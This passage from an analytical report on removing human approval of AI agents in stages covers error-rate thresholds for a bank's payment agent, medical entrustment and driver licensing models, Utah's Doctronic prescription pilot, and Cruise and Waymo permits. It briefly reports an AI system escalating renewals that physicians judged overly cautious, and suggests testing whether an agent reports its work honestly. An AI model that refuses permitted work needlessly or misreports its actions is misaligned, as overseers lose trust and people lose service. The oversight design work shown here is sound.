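A bank can turn this into a threshold by starting from the loss it is willing to accept. Let N be the number of payments the agent will send in a year without approval, L the loss from each wrong one, and B the average yearly loss the bank will tolerate. The error rate must then be no higher than B ÷ (N × L). Putting that into the rule of three, with a catch rate of c, gives the number of clean cases the bank needs:

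n = 3 × N × L ÷ (c × B)

Suppose the agent sends 10,000 payments a year, each wrong payment loses the bank $4,000, and the bank will accept $20,000 a year in losses. That allows five wrong payments a year, or 1 in 2,000. The table shows the number of clean cases required, and how that number changes if the bank limits the loss from any one error to $400.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Loss of $4,000 per error | Loss capped at $400 |
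|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,000 | 600 |
| 60% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 13.6% | about 44,000 | about 4,400 |

With a reviewer who catches 60%, an agent that handles 100 payments a day would need 100 days to collect the 10,000 cases, more than three times as long as a one-month limit on the evidence allows. With the cap, it would need ten days. The cap helps the bank more than any realistic improvement in its reviewer would. It has to cover repeated payments to the same account as well as single ones, or an agent could lose $4,000 over ten payments.

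These figures are averages. An agent that averages five wrong payments a year will send eight or more in about one year out of eight, so a bank that could not absorb $32,000 should set B lower. The result still depends on the assumptions of similar cases, independent errors and unchanged behaviour. Each can only be partly checked, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

The bank might ask only whether its reviewer is worth the money. At the costs given earlier, the reviewer has to correct more than 1 payment in 4,000. The bank can count corrections directly, so it doesn't need to know the catch rate. After 12,000 payments without a correction, it can be fairly confident that the reviews cost more than they save. This holds whether the agent is excellent and the reviewer careful, or the agent is poor and the reviewer never reads anything. In the second case, the bank can stop paying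 for the reviews, but it shouldn't let the agent go on sending payments of that size.

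## Whether the training of doctors and drivers is a fair model

Supporters of earned autonomy compare agents to trainee doctors, and the stages they propose also resemble those of a driving licence. Hospitals often let young doctors work alone after a few dozen recorded observations, whereas a bank needs about 30,000 error-free payments to show that its agent errs less than once in 10,000. Researchers have studied medical training and driver licensing for years, so there is some evidence on how well they work and how much of each would suit an agent.

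### A lumbar puncture at five levels

In 2005 Olle ten Cate, who studies medical education in Utrecht, introduced entrustable professional activities, which are units of work that a supervisor can trust a trainee to do. As ten Cate explains in *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), supervisors found it hard to mark trainees on broad qualities such as professionalism, and the marks were a poor guide to whether someone could work alone. Removing a gallbladder is one such activity, but lifelong learning is not, because a supervisor cannot decide that a trainee may do it unsupervised from a given date.

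*Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* (ten Cate, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes five levels of supervision. The table applies each level to one of ten Cate's examples, a lumbar puncture in a child, in which a doctor puts a needle into the lower back to draw fluid. It also gives the nearest arrangement for the bank's payment agent.

| Level | The trainee | The payment agent |
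|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches | Prepares repairs that nobody uses |
| 2 | Does the puncture with a supervisor in the room | Sends each payment after a clerk approves it |
| 3 | Does it alone, with a supervisor close by | Sends payments and asks a clerk when unsure |
| 4 | Does it with only distant oversight | Sends payments, and a clerk checks a sample later |
| 5 | Supervises junior trainees | Reviews other agents' payments |

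Level 3 is divided into smaller steps for medical students. At first the supervisor is nearby and double-checks all the student's findings, and later only the key ones. Eventually the supervisor may be elsewhere, reachable by phone, and review the findings remotely. A bank could take similar steps with an AI agent's payments instead of going straight from approving every payment to approving none.

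An automatic reviewer would be at level 5. In medicine, the job of reviewing others' work goes to people who can already do that work unsupervised, but companies have given it to models that were never used to do the work they review.

### Permission for one afternoon and permission from now on

A supervisor who lets a trainee do one lumbar puncture on one patient makes an ad hoc decision. The decision depends on the patient, the urgency and who else is on the ward, and often on gut feeling. *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* stresses that it sets no precedent. A summative decision gives lasting permission for one activity, such as lumbar puncture, much as a driving licence gives lasting permission to drive. Ideally, a committee makes this decision using evidence from many occasions. North American programmes use only ad hoc decisions in formal assessment, while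 summative decisions are becoming the main focus in the Netherlands.

Ten Cate and colleagues describe the evidence needed for one early summative decision, which lets a medical student do routine check-ups of stable adults. The student must have taken each type of measurement, such as blood pressure or temperature, at least five times. Experienced staff must have watched each type at least twice and found it satisfactory. The student must also discuss a case with a qualified professional, who can ask what the student would have done with a different patient. The student can then work without a supervisor in the room, but the permission lapses after a year without practice. A trainee who moves to another hospital may need a brief re-check.

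Many Claude Code users have written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Such a rule grants a lasting permission, whereas approving a single command is an ad hoc decision. Ten Cate and colleagues recommend that several staff members sign off on lasting permissions, but the Claude Code user decides alone, often in the middle of a task.

### How many observations a judgement needs

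*Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 45,526 observations of 466 ear, nose and throat residents (doctors in specialist training) in Taiwan. After each observation, a senior doctor rated how much supervision the resident needed. Differences between residents accounted for only 26.9% of the variation in these ratings. The particular encounter and unexplained error accounted for 40.1%, and 21.2% depended on who did the rating, including how that person rated particular residents.

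Averaging many ratings removes much of this noise. For n observations spread over k raters, t activities and s workplace settings, their figures give a dependability of:

Φ = 26.9 ÷ (26.9 + 40.1/n + 21.2/k + 6.2/t + 2.5/s + 3.1/(k × t))

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in residents' average ratings comes from real differences between them. A single observation gives 0.27. Twenty observations by five raters, across five activities and three settings, give 0.76, and thirty by six raters, across six activities and four settings, give 0.80. If one person did all thirty, the reliability would be about 0.52, and a thousand observations by that person would raise it to 0.53. Similarly, a bank whose agent has a thousand approvals from the same clerk can't separate the agent's quality from the clerk's habits.

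Chen and colleagues warn against using these numbers as a standard for promotion. The numbers show how reliable a resident's overall rating is, not whether the resident can safely do a particular operation. Other programmes may need different numbers. A study of anaesthesia trainees, *There is no "too small" for frequent workplace-based assessment*, calculated that 12 assessments by four supervisors were enough for a reliable rating. But trainees and supervisors disagreed about the right level of supervision in 33% of cases, and trainees tended to rate themselves as slightly less independent than their supervisors did.

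Committees sometimes base their decisions on much less. *Comparing Entrustment Decision-Making Outcomes of the Core Entrustable Professional Activities Pilot, 2019-2020* reports that, for one activity, American committees judged 250 of 390 students ready for indirect supervision with at most three workplace observations on file. The committees may have relied on other evidence. For another activity, they could not reach a decision about 35 of 41 students with equally few observations.

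### Honesty and asking for help

Ten Cate lists four conditions for trusting a trainee: ability, integrity, reliability and humility. Humility here means knowing one's limits and being willing to ask for help. A trainee may realise that a puncture is too difficult and still not want to wake the supervisor. Integrity includes telling the truth about what one did and admitting what one should have done. Humility and integrity matter more once the supervisor leaves the room, because the supervisor may then hear about a problem only if the trainee reports it.

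An agent's correction rate reflects its ability and reliability but gives little information about its honesty or whether it asks for help when it should. The bank could test whether the agent asks for help by giving it cases it should not settle alone, such as a transfer that could belong to either of two customers with the same name. It could test honesty by comparing the agent's account of its work with the payment system's log. An agent that repairs 98% of payments correctly but guesses at the rest is less suitable for level 3 than one that repairs 90% correctly and asks about the other 10%.

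### Supervisors who pass weak trainees

Entrustment also depends on supervisors reporting what they think of a trainee, which some don't do. Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, surveyed Australian dermatologists who supervise trainees. Six of 48 admitted that in the past year they had avoided failing a trainee who deserved it, and 8 of 45 had given a higher grade than they thought the trainee had earned. Those who had avoided failing someone reported more discomfort with assessment. The numbers are small, fewer than half of the supervisors answered the survey, and some who did may not have wanted to admit to either practice.

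Embarrassment doesn't seem to be the only reason assessors pass poor trainees. Scarff and colleagues cite an experiment in which 17.7% of assessors passed a simulated trainee whose performance was clearly unsatisfactory, even though they didn't know the trainee or have to deliver the verdict. *Failure to fail* (Rudland and Rennie, 2022) discusses a study in which low evaluations became rarer over 15 years and junior staff gave fewer of them than senior staff. Better teaching may explain part of the decline.

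A clerk has no reason to spare an agent's feelings, as a supervisor might with a trainee. But the clerk may feel pressure to rate the agent well if a manager has already announced the savings from automation. The bank should therefore give the job of judging the agent's record to someone who doesn't benefit if human approval is removed.

### What happens to patients

The best evidence on closer supervision comes from a randomised trial, reported in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018). In random order, 22 senior doctors at one hospital spent one period joining residents' rounds of patients already admitted and another staying available but not joining. There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when the senior doctors joined and 107.6 when they didn't. That is 15% fewer, but the difference could easily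 be chance, so joining rounds may have a useful benefit or none. The trial doesn't show what would happen without any supervision.

The senior doctors' presence also led interns, the most junior doctors, to speak less (55 minutes on average instead of 64) and feel less autonomous. The senior doctors rated the quality of care higher when they took part, which is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own sense of how much they help.

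*Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) followed 24,523 patients in the UK. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death within four months was about the same whether or not a consultant (a fully trained specialist) was in the operating theatre with the resident. The unsupervised residents' patients had fewer repeat operations (1.7% against 3.3%) and less acute kidney injury (1.8% against 5.0%).

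Consultants probably stayed for the harder cases, which is a likelier explanation for the kidney damage than their presence in the room. The supervised group included more patients with severe illness and kidney failure, and statistical adjustment can't account for everything a surgeon notices about a patient. If consultants did stay for the harder cases, the hospitals were using entrustment as intended, by giving residents independence on cases they could handle.

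How soon a senior doctor steps in may also matter. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* found that patients in three Taiwanese hospitals were no more likely to return within three days when residents had worked alone for 30 to 120 minutes than when residents had worked alone for less than 30, but more returned when it was over 120. These were not randomised comparisons either, but they suggest that a delayed check can work if it comes early enough to change the treatment. A bank might similarly hold payments for an hour so that a clerk can stop one before the money leaves.

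These studies suggest that residents can do a lot under less supervision with little measurable harm. They don't show that formal entrustment decisions pick the right residents. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* cites a systematic review in which most studies of workplace assessment were small, came from a single centre and did not measure patient safety.

### Restricting night driving and passengers first

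Graduated driver licensing began in New Zealand in 1987, and every American state now has some version of it. *Teenagers*, a guide by Weast from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes three stages. Learners first drive under supervision. After passing a road test, they get a licence that restricts risky driving, mainly driving at night or with teenage passengers, and they get a full licence later.

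*Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt, Teoh and colleagues, 2010) compared American licensing laws, using drivers aged 30 to 59 to account for other influences on crashes. Under laws rated good, the fatal crash rate among 15- to 17-year-olds was 30% lower than under laws rated poor. According to IIHS's *Graduated licensing calculator*, a night restriction from 9 p.m. cuts teenage drivers' fatal crash rate by an estimated 18%. Compared with allowing two or more teenage passengers, banning them cuts the rate by an estimated 21%, and allowing one cuts it by 7%.

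Practice and training did less to prevent crashes. In IIHS's *GDL methodology*, extra hours of supervised practice had no significant effect on fatal crashes, though they reduced insurance claims. Weast reports that American high school driver education does little or nothing to reduce crashes, and that skid training seems to increase them, possibly because it makes young drivers overconfident.

The IIHS figures count fatal crashes per 100,000 teenagers, not per mile, so part of the benefit may come from teenagers driving less. The evidence is also observational. But the restrictions don't seem to just postpone crashes, since Weast cites recent studies in which older teenagers did not crash more once they had outgrown the restrictions. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* also linked Queensland's limit on night-time passengers to fewer crashes, although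 the evidence was weaker for fatal and serious crashes.

Northern Ireland started the UK's first graduated driver licensing scheme on 1 October 2026. 4ni's *Assembly Approves Graduated Driver Licensing For October Rollout* (2026) lists a six-month minimum learning period and, for new drivers under 24, limits on passengers between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. The same package removed the 45 mph speed limit for learners and new drivers, so the government replaced a general restriction with narrower ones aimed at risky situations.

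Driver licensing is a better model for the payment agent than hospital training in one respect, because it doesn't depend on proving that each new driver is safe. Most drivers crash too rarely for their records to show that. The bank could likewise let the agent send payments without approval only during office hours, when staff can step in, and limit how many customers one mistake can affect. These limits would reduce the damage even if the bank had misjudged the agent.

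### Proposals to treat AI like a trainee

Ten Cate and others have applied entrustment to AI. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) propose judging AI tools used in medical education, including programs that screen applications to medical school, on ability, integrity and benevolence, with an entrustment scale made for AI. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (2026) also argues for granting permission task by task. A model might be trusted to explain a concept in a new way but not to decide whether a student should progress.

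*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes staged autonomy for AI in patient care. An AI assistant would start by checking the output of a conventional, rule-based program against the patient's circumstances and flagging discrepancies. Once its reliability was confirmed, it could recommend alternatives, and later perhaps take a direct part in a few defined tasks under supervision. *AI-PACE* (2026) argues that doctors should judge AI output as they would a junior colleague's work, and that their teachers should check that they have enough clinical judgment to do so.

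These designs offer little evidence that promoting an AI system in stages prevents harm. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (2026) derives its conditions for "earned delegation" from regulations and earlier studies, without a formal consensus process. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has validated its framework for allocating tasks. Healthcare AI also rarely acts alone yet, except in cases such as Utah's prescription pilot, so there is little independence to study. In the 20 interviews behind *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), people working on healthcare AI described systems that companies call agentic but that clinics rarely allow to act alone.

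### What a bank could copy

The hospital's procedures suit an agent fairly well. A trainee's permission covers one activity, widens in steps and can lapse. Several people contribute to a lasting decision, and a trainee in a new workplace is assessed again. The Digital Apprentice has separate permissions and automatic demotion, but its formula doesn't require more than one reviewer. A bank could easily add that requirement.

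After thirty cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. A hospital can accept so few cases because it knows much more about the trainee, who has been through medical school, resembles thousands of earlier trainees and will usually call for help. The bank has no such history for a new model, so it would be a mistake to require only thirty cases there too.

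### Where an agent differs from a trainee

Copies of an agent share the same faults, unlike medical residents, who make different mistakes. Suppose one resident in 100 has a serious hidden fault, and so does one model in 100. A hospital with 100 residents will have one faulty resident on average. A bank that runs 100 copies of one model will probably have no faulty copies, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are faulty. The bank also averages one faulty copy, but its worst case is far worse. But copies can build up a shared record quickly, and the developer can correct a known fault in all of them at once.

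An update can also replace the agent overnight. Ten Cate and colleagues suggest that permissions lapse after one to five years without practice, which makes sense for people whose skills fade slowly. The payment agent's skills don't fade without practice, but after an update it may be a different model from the one the clerks approved. Hsu and colleagues' rule of retesting after a material change therefore suits an agent better.

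A person's skill at one task is also a better guide to their skill at another than an agent's is. In the Taiwanese data, only 2% of the variation in ratings came from particular residents being better or worse at particular activities. A resident who managed ear disease well was usually good at managing nosebleeds too. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves its models. The comparison is loose, because the coding tasks may have been harder, and residents at different stages of training differ a lot overall, which would lower the 2% figure. Still, ten Cate and colleagues combine small activities into larger ones and recommend not many more than ten summative decisions a year. Their approach relies on skill at one activity carrying over to others, so a bank should use narrower activities for its agent until it has evidence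 that the agent's skills carry over too.

An agent also faces no professional penalty. A careless doctor can lose a licence and a career, while the bank can only switch the agent off. It is hard to tell how much of a resident's carefulness comes from fear of punishment. In any case, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* points out that giving a task to an AI system does not transfer legal responsibility to it.

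Hospitals also have a reason to take risks that doesn't apply to a bank. Ten Cate, Hart and colleagues (2016) warn in *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training* that waiting too long to entrust a trainee can hold back their development, while entrusting them carelessly endangers patients. If no trainee ever did a lumbar puncture alone, there would eventually be no doctors who could. The bank's agent doesn't need to send payments unsupervised to develop, so if asking a clerk about the large payments takes little time, the bank can keep doing so indefinitely.

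## What happened when approval was removed in stages

Hospitals loosen supervision in steps, and a few organisations have begun to remove human control of AI systems in the same way. The bank could do this with its payment agent in four steps. First, the agent prepares payments that nobody sends. Then it proposes real payments and a clerk approves each one. Next, it sends payments itself and the clerk checks each one afterwards. Finally, the clerk checks only a sample.

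These steps carry very different risks. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 payments a month, ten of them are wrong, and the clerk notices every error in the payments they look at. If the clerk approves every payment in advance, no wrong payment leaves the bank. If the clerk checks payments only after they are sent, all ten leave, and the bank has to try to get the money back. If the clerk checks a random 10%, they find about one of the ten, and the bank learns of the others only if someone complains. Checking afterwards is therefore the first step that can cost customers money, but also the first at which the bank can see how the agent works without approval.

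The bank can also start with a few customers or with small domestic payments, and add more once those go well. It shouldn't add foreign payments in the same week that it stops approving payments in advance, because if errors rose, it couldn't tell which change was the cause. It should also decide beforehand what result would allow the next step, because a plan to move on after 250 payments would let even a bad agent advance.

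### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. Normally only licensed professionals may do this, but Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", which lets it waive rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a waiver only if the agency that regulates the profession also signs it, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

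*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an AI system that handles renewals for about 190 medicines at $4 each. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system compares the photo with Surescripts, a database that shows which prescriptions the patient has filled, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The pharmacist is told that the renewal came from an AI system, and either the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

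### What the three phases require

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the rules for removing physicians' approval. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Measures added in this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
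| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, speed |

The signed agreement counts patients, with no separate count for each group of medicines. It requires physicians to review every decision in phase two, and sampling starts only in phase three. Press accounts differ from the agreement. Nonalgorithmic describes advance review of the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. HLTH (2026) reported a review of the first 250 refills and then a 10% sample, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also puts 10% sampling in the second phase. The director of the AI office can amend the plan in writing, so practice may have changed since the agreement was signed.

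The agreement sorts the medicines into at least nine classes, so requiring 250 requests in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews in advance. Under the signed version, the first 250 patients could include many who take statins for cholesterol and hardly anyone who takes apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and both drugs would still move to phase two together. A separate count for each class would be a better safeguard, for the same reason that a bank should keep a separate record for each of its agent's tasks.

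The agreement names "benchmarks", such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but sets no value that any of them has to reach. Read literally, it lets the pilot move on when enough patients have gone through it. The state later added a condition in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), which requires "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can begin but also gives no figure. Even a perfect result would prove little about rare harms, since 250 cases without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1%.

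### The first five months

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. When it recommended renewal, the first physician agreed 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then looked at the cases the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers for every 1,000 cases.

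| The AI's decision | Physicians' judgment | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure flatters the AI. Because the second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had reviewed every recommended renewal and questioned 9% of them, as the first ones did, both physicians would have approved only about 85%. (The two would question 9% each, with 3% in common, so at least one would question 15%.)

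Disagreement between physicians doesn't show that the AI was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a sensible comparison for a task on which competent people differ. But the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys had got worse without the patient knowing, the AI and both physicians could agree on a renewal that a blood test would have ruled out.

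Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, which the company wants to automate. They may have been fair, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how carefully they read. Planting a few errors, such as a renewal for a patient who had reported a dangerous interaction, would have helped to test this.

The state and the company drew different conclusions from the escalations. In a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said that the office wasn't in a hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. If it does, the AI will approve renewals that it used to send to a physician, and phase one contains no record of how well it approves those. The company should then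 go back to reviewing them in advance, even if it has otherwise reached phase two.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. A patient who keeps renewing a drug without being reassessed may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

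The state refused the next day, replying that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks. It also invited the board to review the results as they came in. The reply is convincing about phase one, when the AI could do little harm without a physician's agreement. But it doesn't resolve the board's main objection, which is about what happens once a physician no longer approves each renewal. The American College of Physicians stated the demand more precisely, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was clear, independently validated evidence of safety.

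In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered what the AI can know about a patient. Surescripts shows which prescriptions someone has filled, but not their blood tests, their blood pressure or a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. The office conceded that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot mainly treats. Yet it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or take a free remote appointment, and ask those who declined why.

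The office's best argument was that people often renew prescriptions with no more information. Utah pharmacists, for example, may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval or the patient's full record. The office also argued that the list of medicines already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and three drugs that prevent clots, and the same memorandum proposes blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone and current laboratory values for the other three.

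The office proposed new limits for specific drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the pilot. The AI would have to ask patients on the clot-preventing drugs about signs of bleeding before each refill, and those patients would have to see a physician after about 90 days. Doctronic would also have to stop renewing short courses of steroids automatically. The office said these concerns came from public comments by members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards. An agreement rate averaged over 190 drugs would hardly have revealed them, which is a good reason to consult specialists before a pilot starts as well as measure results afterwards. The later slides for the board list one drug as removed and the process for certain others as clarified.

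### Who answers for a renewal

The agreement leaves it unclear who is responsible for a renewal in the later phases. A physician can be the named prescriber for the AI's renewals without ever dealing with the patient, and the state agreed not to discipline a physician for doing only that. This protects the physician from blame for a decision that someone else's software made, but it also leaves the patient without the usual person to complain about.

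Doctronic's terms of service made the problem worse. In May they included a statement that the company could not be liable for medical malpractice, and they capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot, and the slides mention changes to clarify liability. But according to an article published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* at the end of August and cited by Nonalgorithmic, the terms still capped damages and required disputes to be settled by individual arbitration. The company does carry malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' right to sue.

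### The pilot at the end of 2026

The pilot moved more slowly than its critics feared. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to start fully automated refills soon. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one. Nonalgorithmic's 19 November account gives no date for moving to phase two.

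Doctronic told the state that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September and that the AI completed fewer than 600, according to an investigation by the radio station KUER that Nonalgorithmic cites. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% of cases in which the AI had earlier recommended renewal. The two figures probably count different things. Many patients may have given up or failed the identity check before the AI made a recommendation, for example. If only completed renewals count, 1,000 further patients would take at least 15 months at the same pace. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12.

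Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 cases, or roughly 2% if these came from about 600 renewals. At that rate, 1,000 renewals a month in phase three would include about 20 that two physicians would have questioned. A monthly sample of 5–10% would find one or two of them, after the patients had received the drug. The company reports no adverse events, and early in the pilot the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, though it mentioned that outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse. But a physician was approving every renewal, so the lack of injuries is weak evidence about the AI alone.

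Ten volunteer clinicians from outside Doctronic have begun checking the company's figures for the state. This is a real improvement on having Doctronic's own physicians review its system, though Nonalgorithmic points out that the volunteers aren't official auditors.

Utah has meanwhile approved other pilots. The agreement for one, with Legion Health, was in place by April, when Drug Topics (2026) cited it. In October the state announced more. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) says they range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic and Legion.

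Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can write initial prescriptions for acne, where no doctor has already chosen the drug. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the pilot has three stages of physician review, and KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) adds that doctors must still review every case. Utah was right to start again with full review, because Doctronic's record on renewals is weak evidence of how well another company's system will make a different decision.

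### Taking the safety driver out of the car

Self-driving cars have gone through the stages that Doctronic has yet to reach. A safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over if the car makes a mistake. This is closer to interrupting an agent than to approving its actions, since the driver doesn't approve each turn. But removing the driver also removes the last person who can prevent a mistake from doing harm.

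California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The permits can limit where, when and how fast the cars drive. In September 2021 the DMV let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, deploy driverless cars in parts of San Francisco, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 miles per hour.

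Like Utah, California set no pass mark at the time. A company applying to deploy its cars had to certify that it had tested them and was satisfied that they were safe. The DMV could reject the application, but its rules set no maximum crash rate.

In August 2023 the Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

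On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing because it judged that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise hadn't at first shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, but Cruise said it had shown the full video. In 2024, in an agreement with the US Department of Justice, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report with federal regulators about the crash.

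The DMV had moved Cruise back to an earlier stage, in which it could still test with a safety driver. Within days the company stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The early stages had shown that the cars could handle ordinary traffic, but they could hardly have included many cases of a person trapped under a car. Pulling over, which is usually safe, was a mistake in that situation.

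### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo continued, and it now has by far the better evidence. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The result depends on Waymo's own estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same roads, but the gap is large, and injury crashes are common enough for a meaningful comparison. Deaths are much rarer, and even if there had been none, 270 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that self-driving cars kill no more people than human drivers do.

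An average over so many miles can also hide a situation that the cars handle badly. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after testing them with employees. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. Such encounters are so rare in 270 million miles that the crash figures would barely change even if the cars mishandled every one.

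California's ban on driverless freeway rides didn't apply to city streets. A week after the ban, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company also paused driverless freeway rides in other states, for the second time that year, though the ban didn't require it.

### Thresholds, checks and withdrawals

All three companies started under rules that allowed them to remove human control in stages but set no required level of performance for doing so. Cruise and Waymo went on to run cars without safety drivers, while physicians were still approving every Doctronic renewal seven months after launch.

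| | Doctronic | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the threshold | Company proposed patient numbers and the state accepted them | Company certified safety and regulators issued permits | Company certified safety and regulators issued permits |
| Who checked the evidence | Company's physicians, later joined by volunteer clinicians | Regulators, relying partly on the company's account | Company's own analysts, for the crash comparison |
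| What the authorities withdrew | One drug | All driverless driving | Freeway driving |

Without a pass mark, whoever decides on the next stage must rely largely on judgment. This isn't always bad, because no single crash rate would have revealed the trouble at the freeway closure. But a company under pressure to grow can always conclude that its results are good enough, and outsiders have no standard to hold it to. Anthropic had even more freedom when it made auto mode the default for successive groups of customers, because it set its own threshold and didn't need a regulator's agreement.

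Outsiders can also detect harm from a robotaxi more easily than harm from an AI system that renews prescriptions. If a robotaxi hits someone, there are usually witnesses, a police report and a damaged vehicle, and American companies must report such crashes to the federal government. If an AI system renews a drug that slowly damages a patient's kidneys, the patient may never connect the damage to the drug. Utah therefore needs independent review more than California does, although it began with less of it.

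Authorities could withdraw part of a permission where they had divided it finely enough beforehand. California could close freeways to Waymo because it could treat them separately from city streets, and Utah could take one drug off a list of 190 while the medical board was asking it to stop everything. Cruise lost much more because the DMV no longer trusted what the company told it. Unlike a fault in freeway driving, a misleading account of one crash casts doubt on every record the company has supplied.

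## When a checkpoint should be brought back

California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a woman along a street. An agent that sends 1,000 payments a day would send 22,000 in that time. A bank that no longer requires human approval of its agent's actions should therefore decide beforehand which events restore the checkpoint automatically and which need a person's judgment.

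### What should trigger a return

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | A payment goes to a stranger | Automatic, for that action class |
| Near miss | The spending cap stops a payment with an extra zero | A person decides |
| Rising error rate | A clerk finds more wrong notes in the daily sample | Automatic, once a statistical test signals |
| Unfamiliar work | The first transfer in a new currency | Automatic, for those cases only |
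| New model, tool or permission | The vendor updates the model | Automatic, before the change takes effect |
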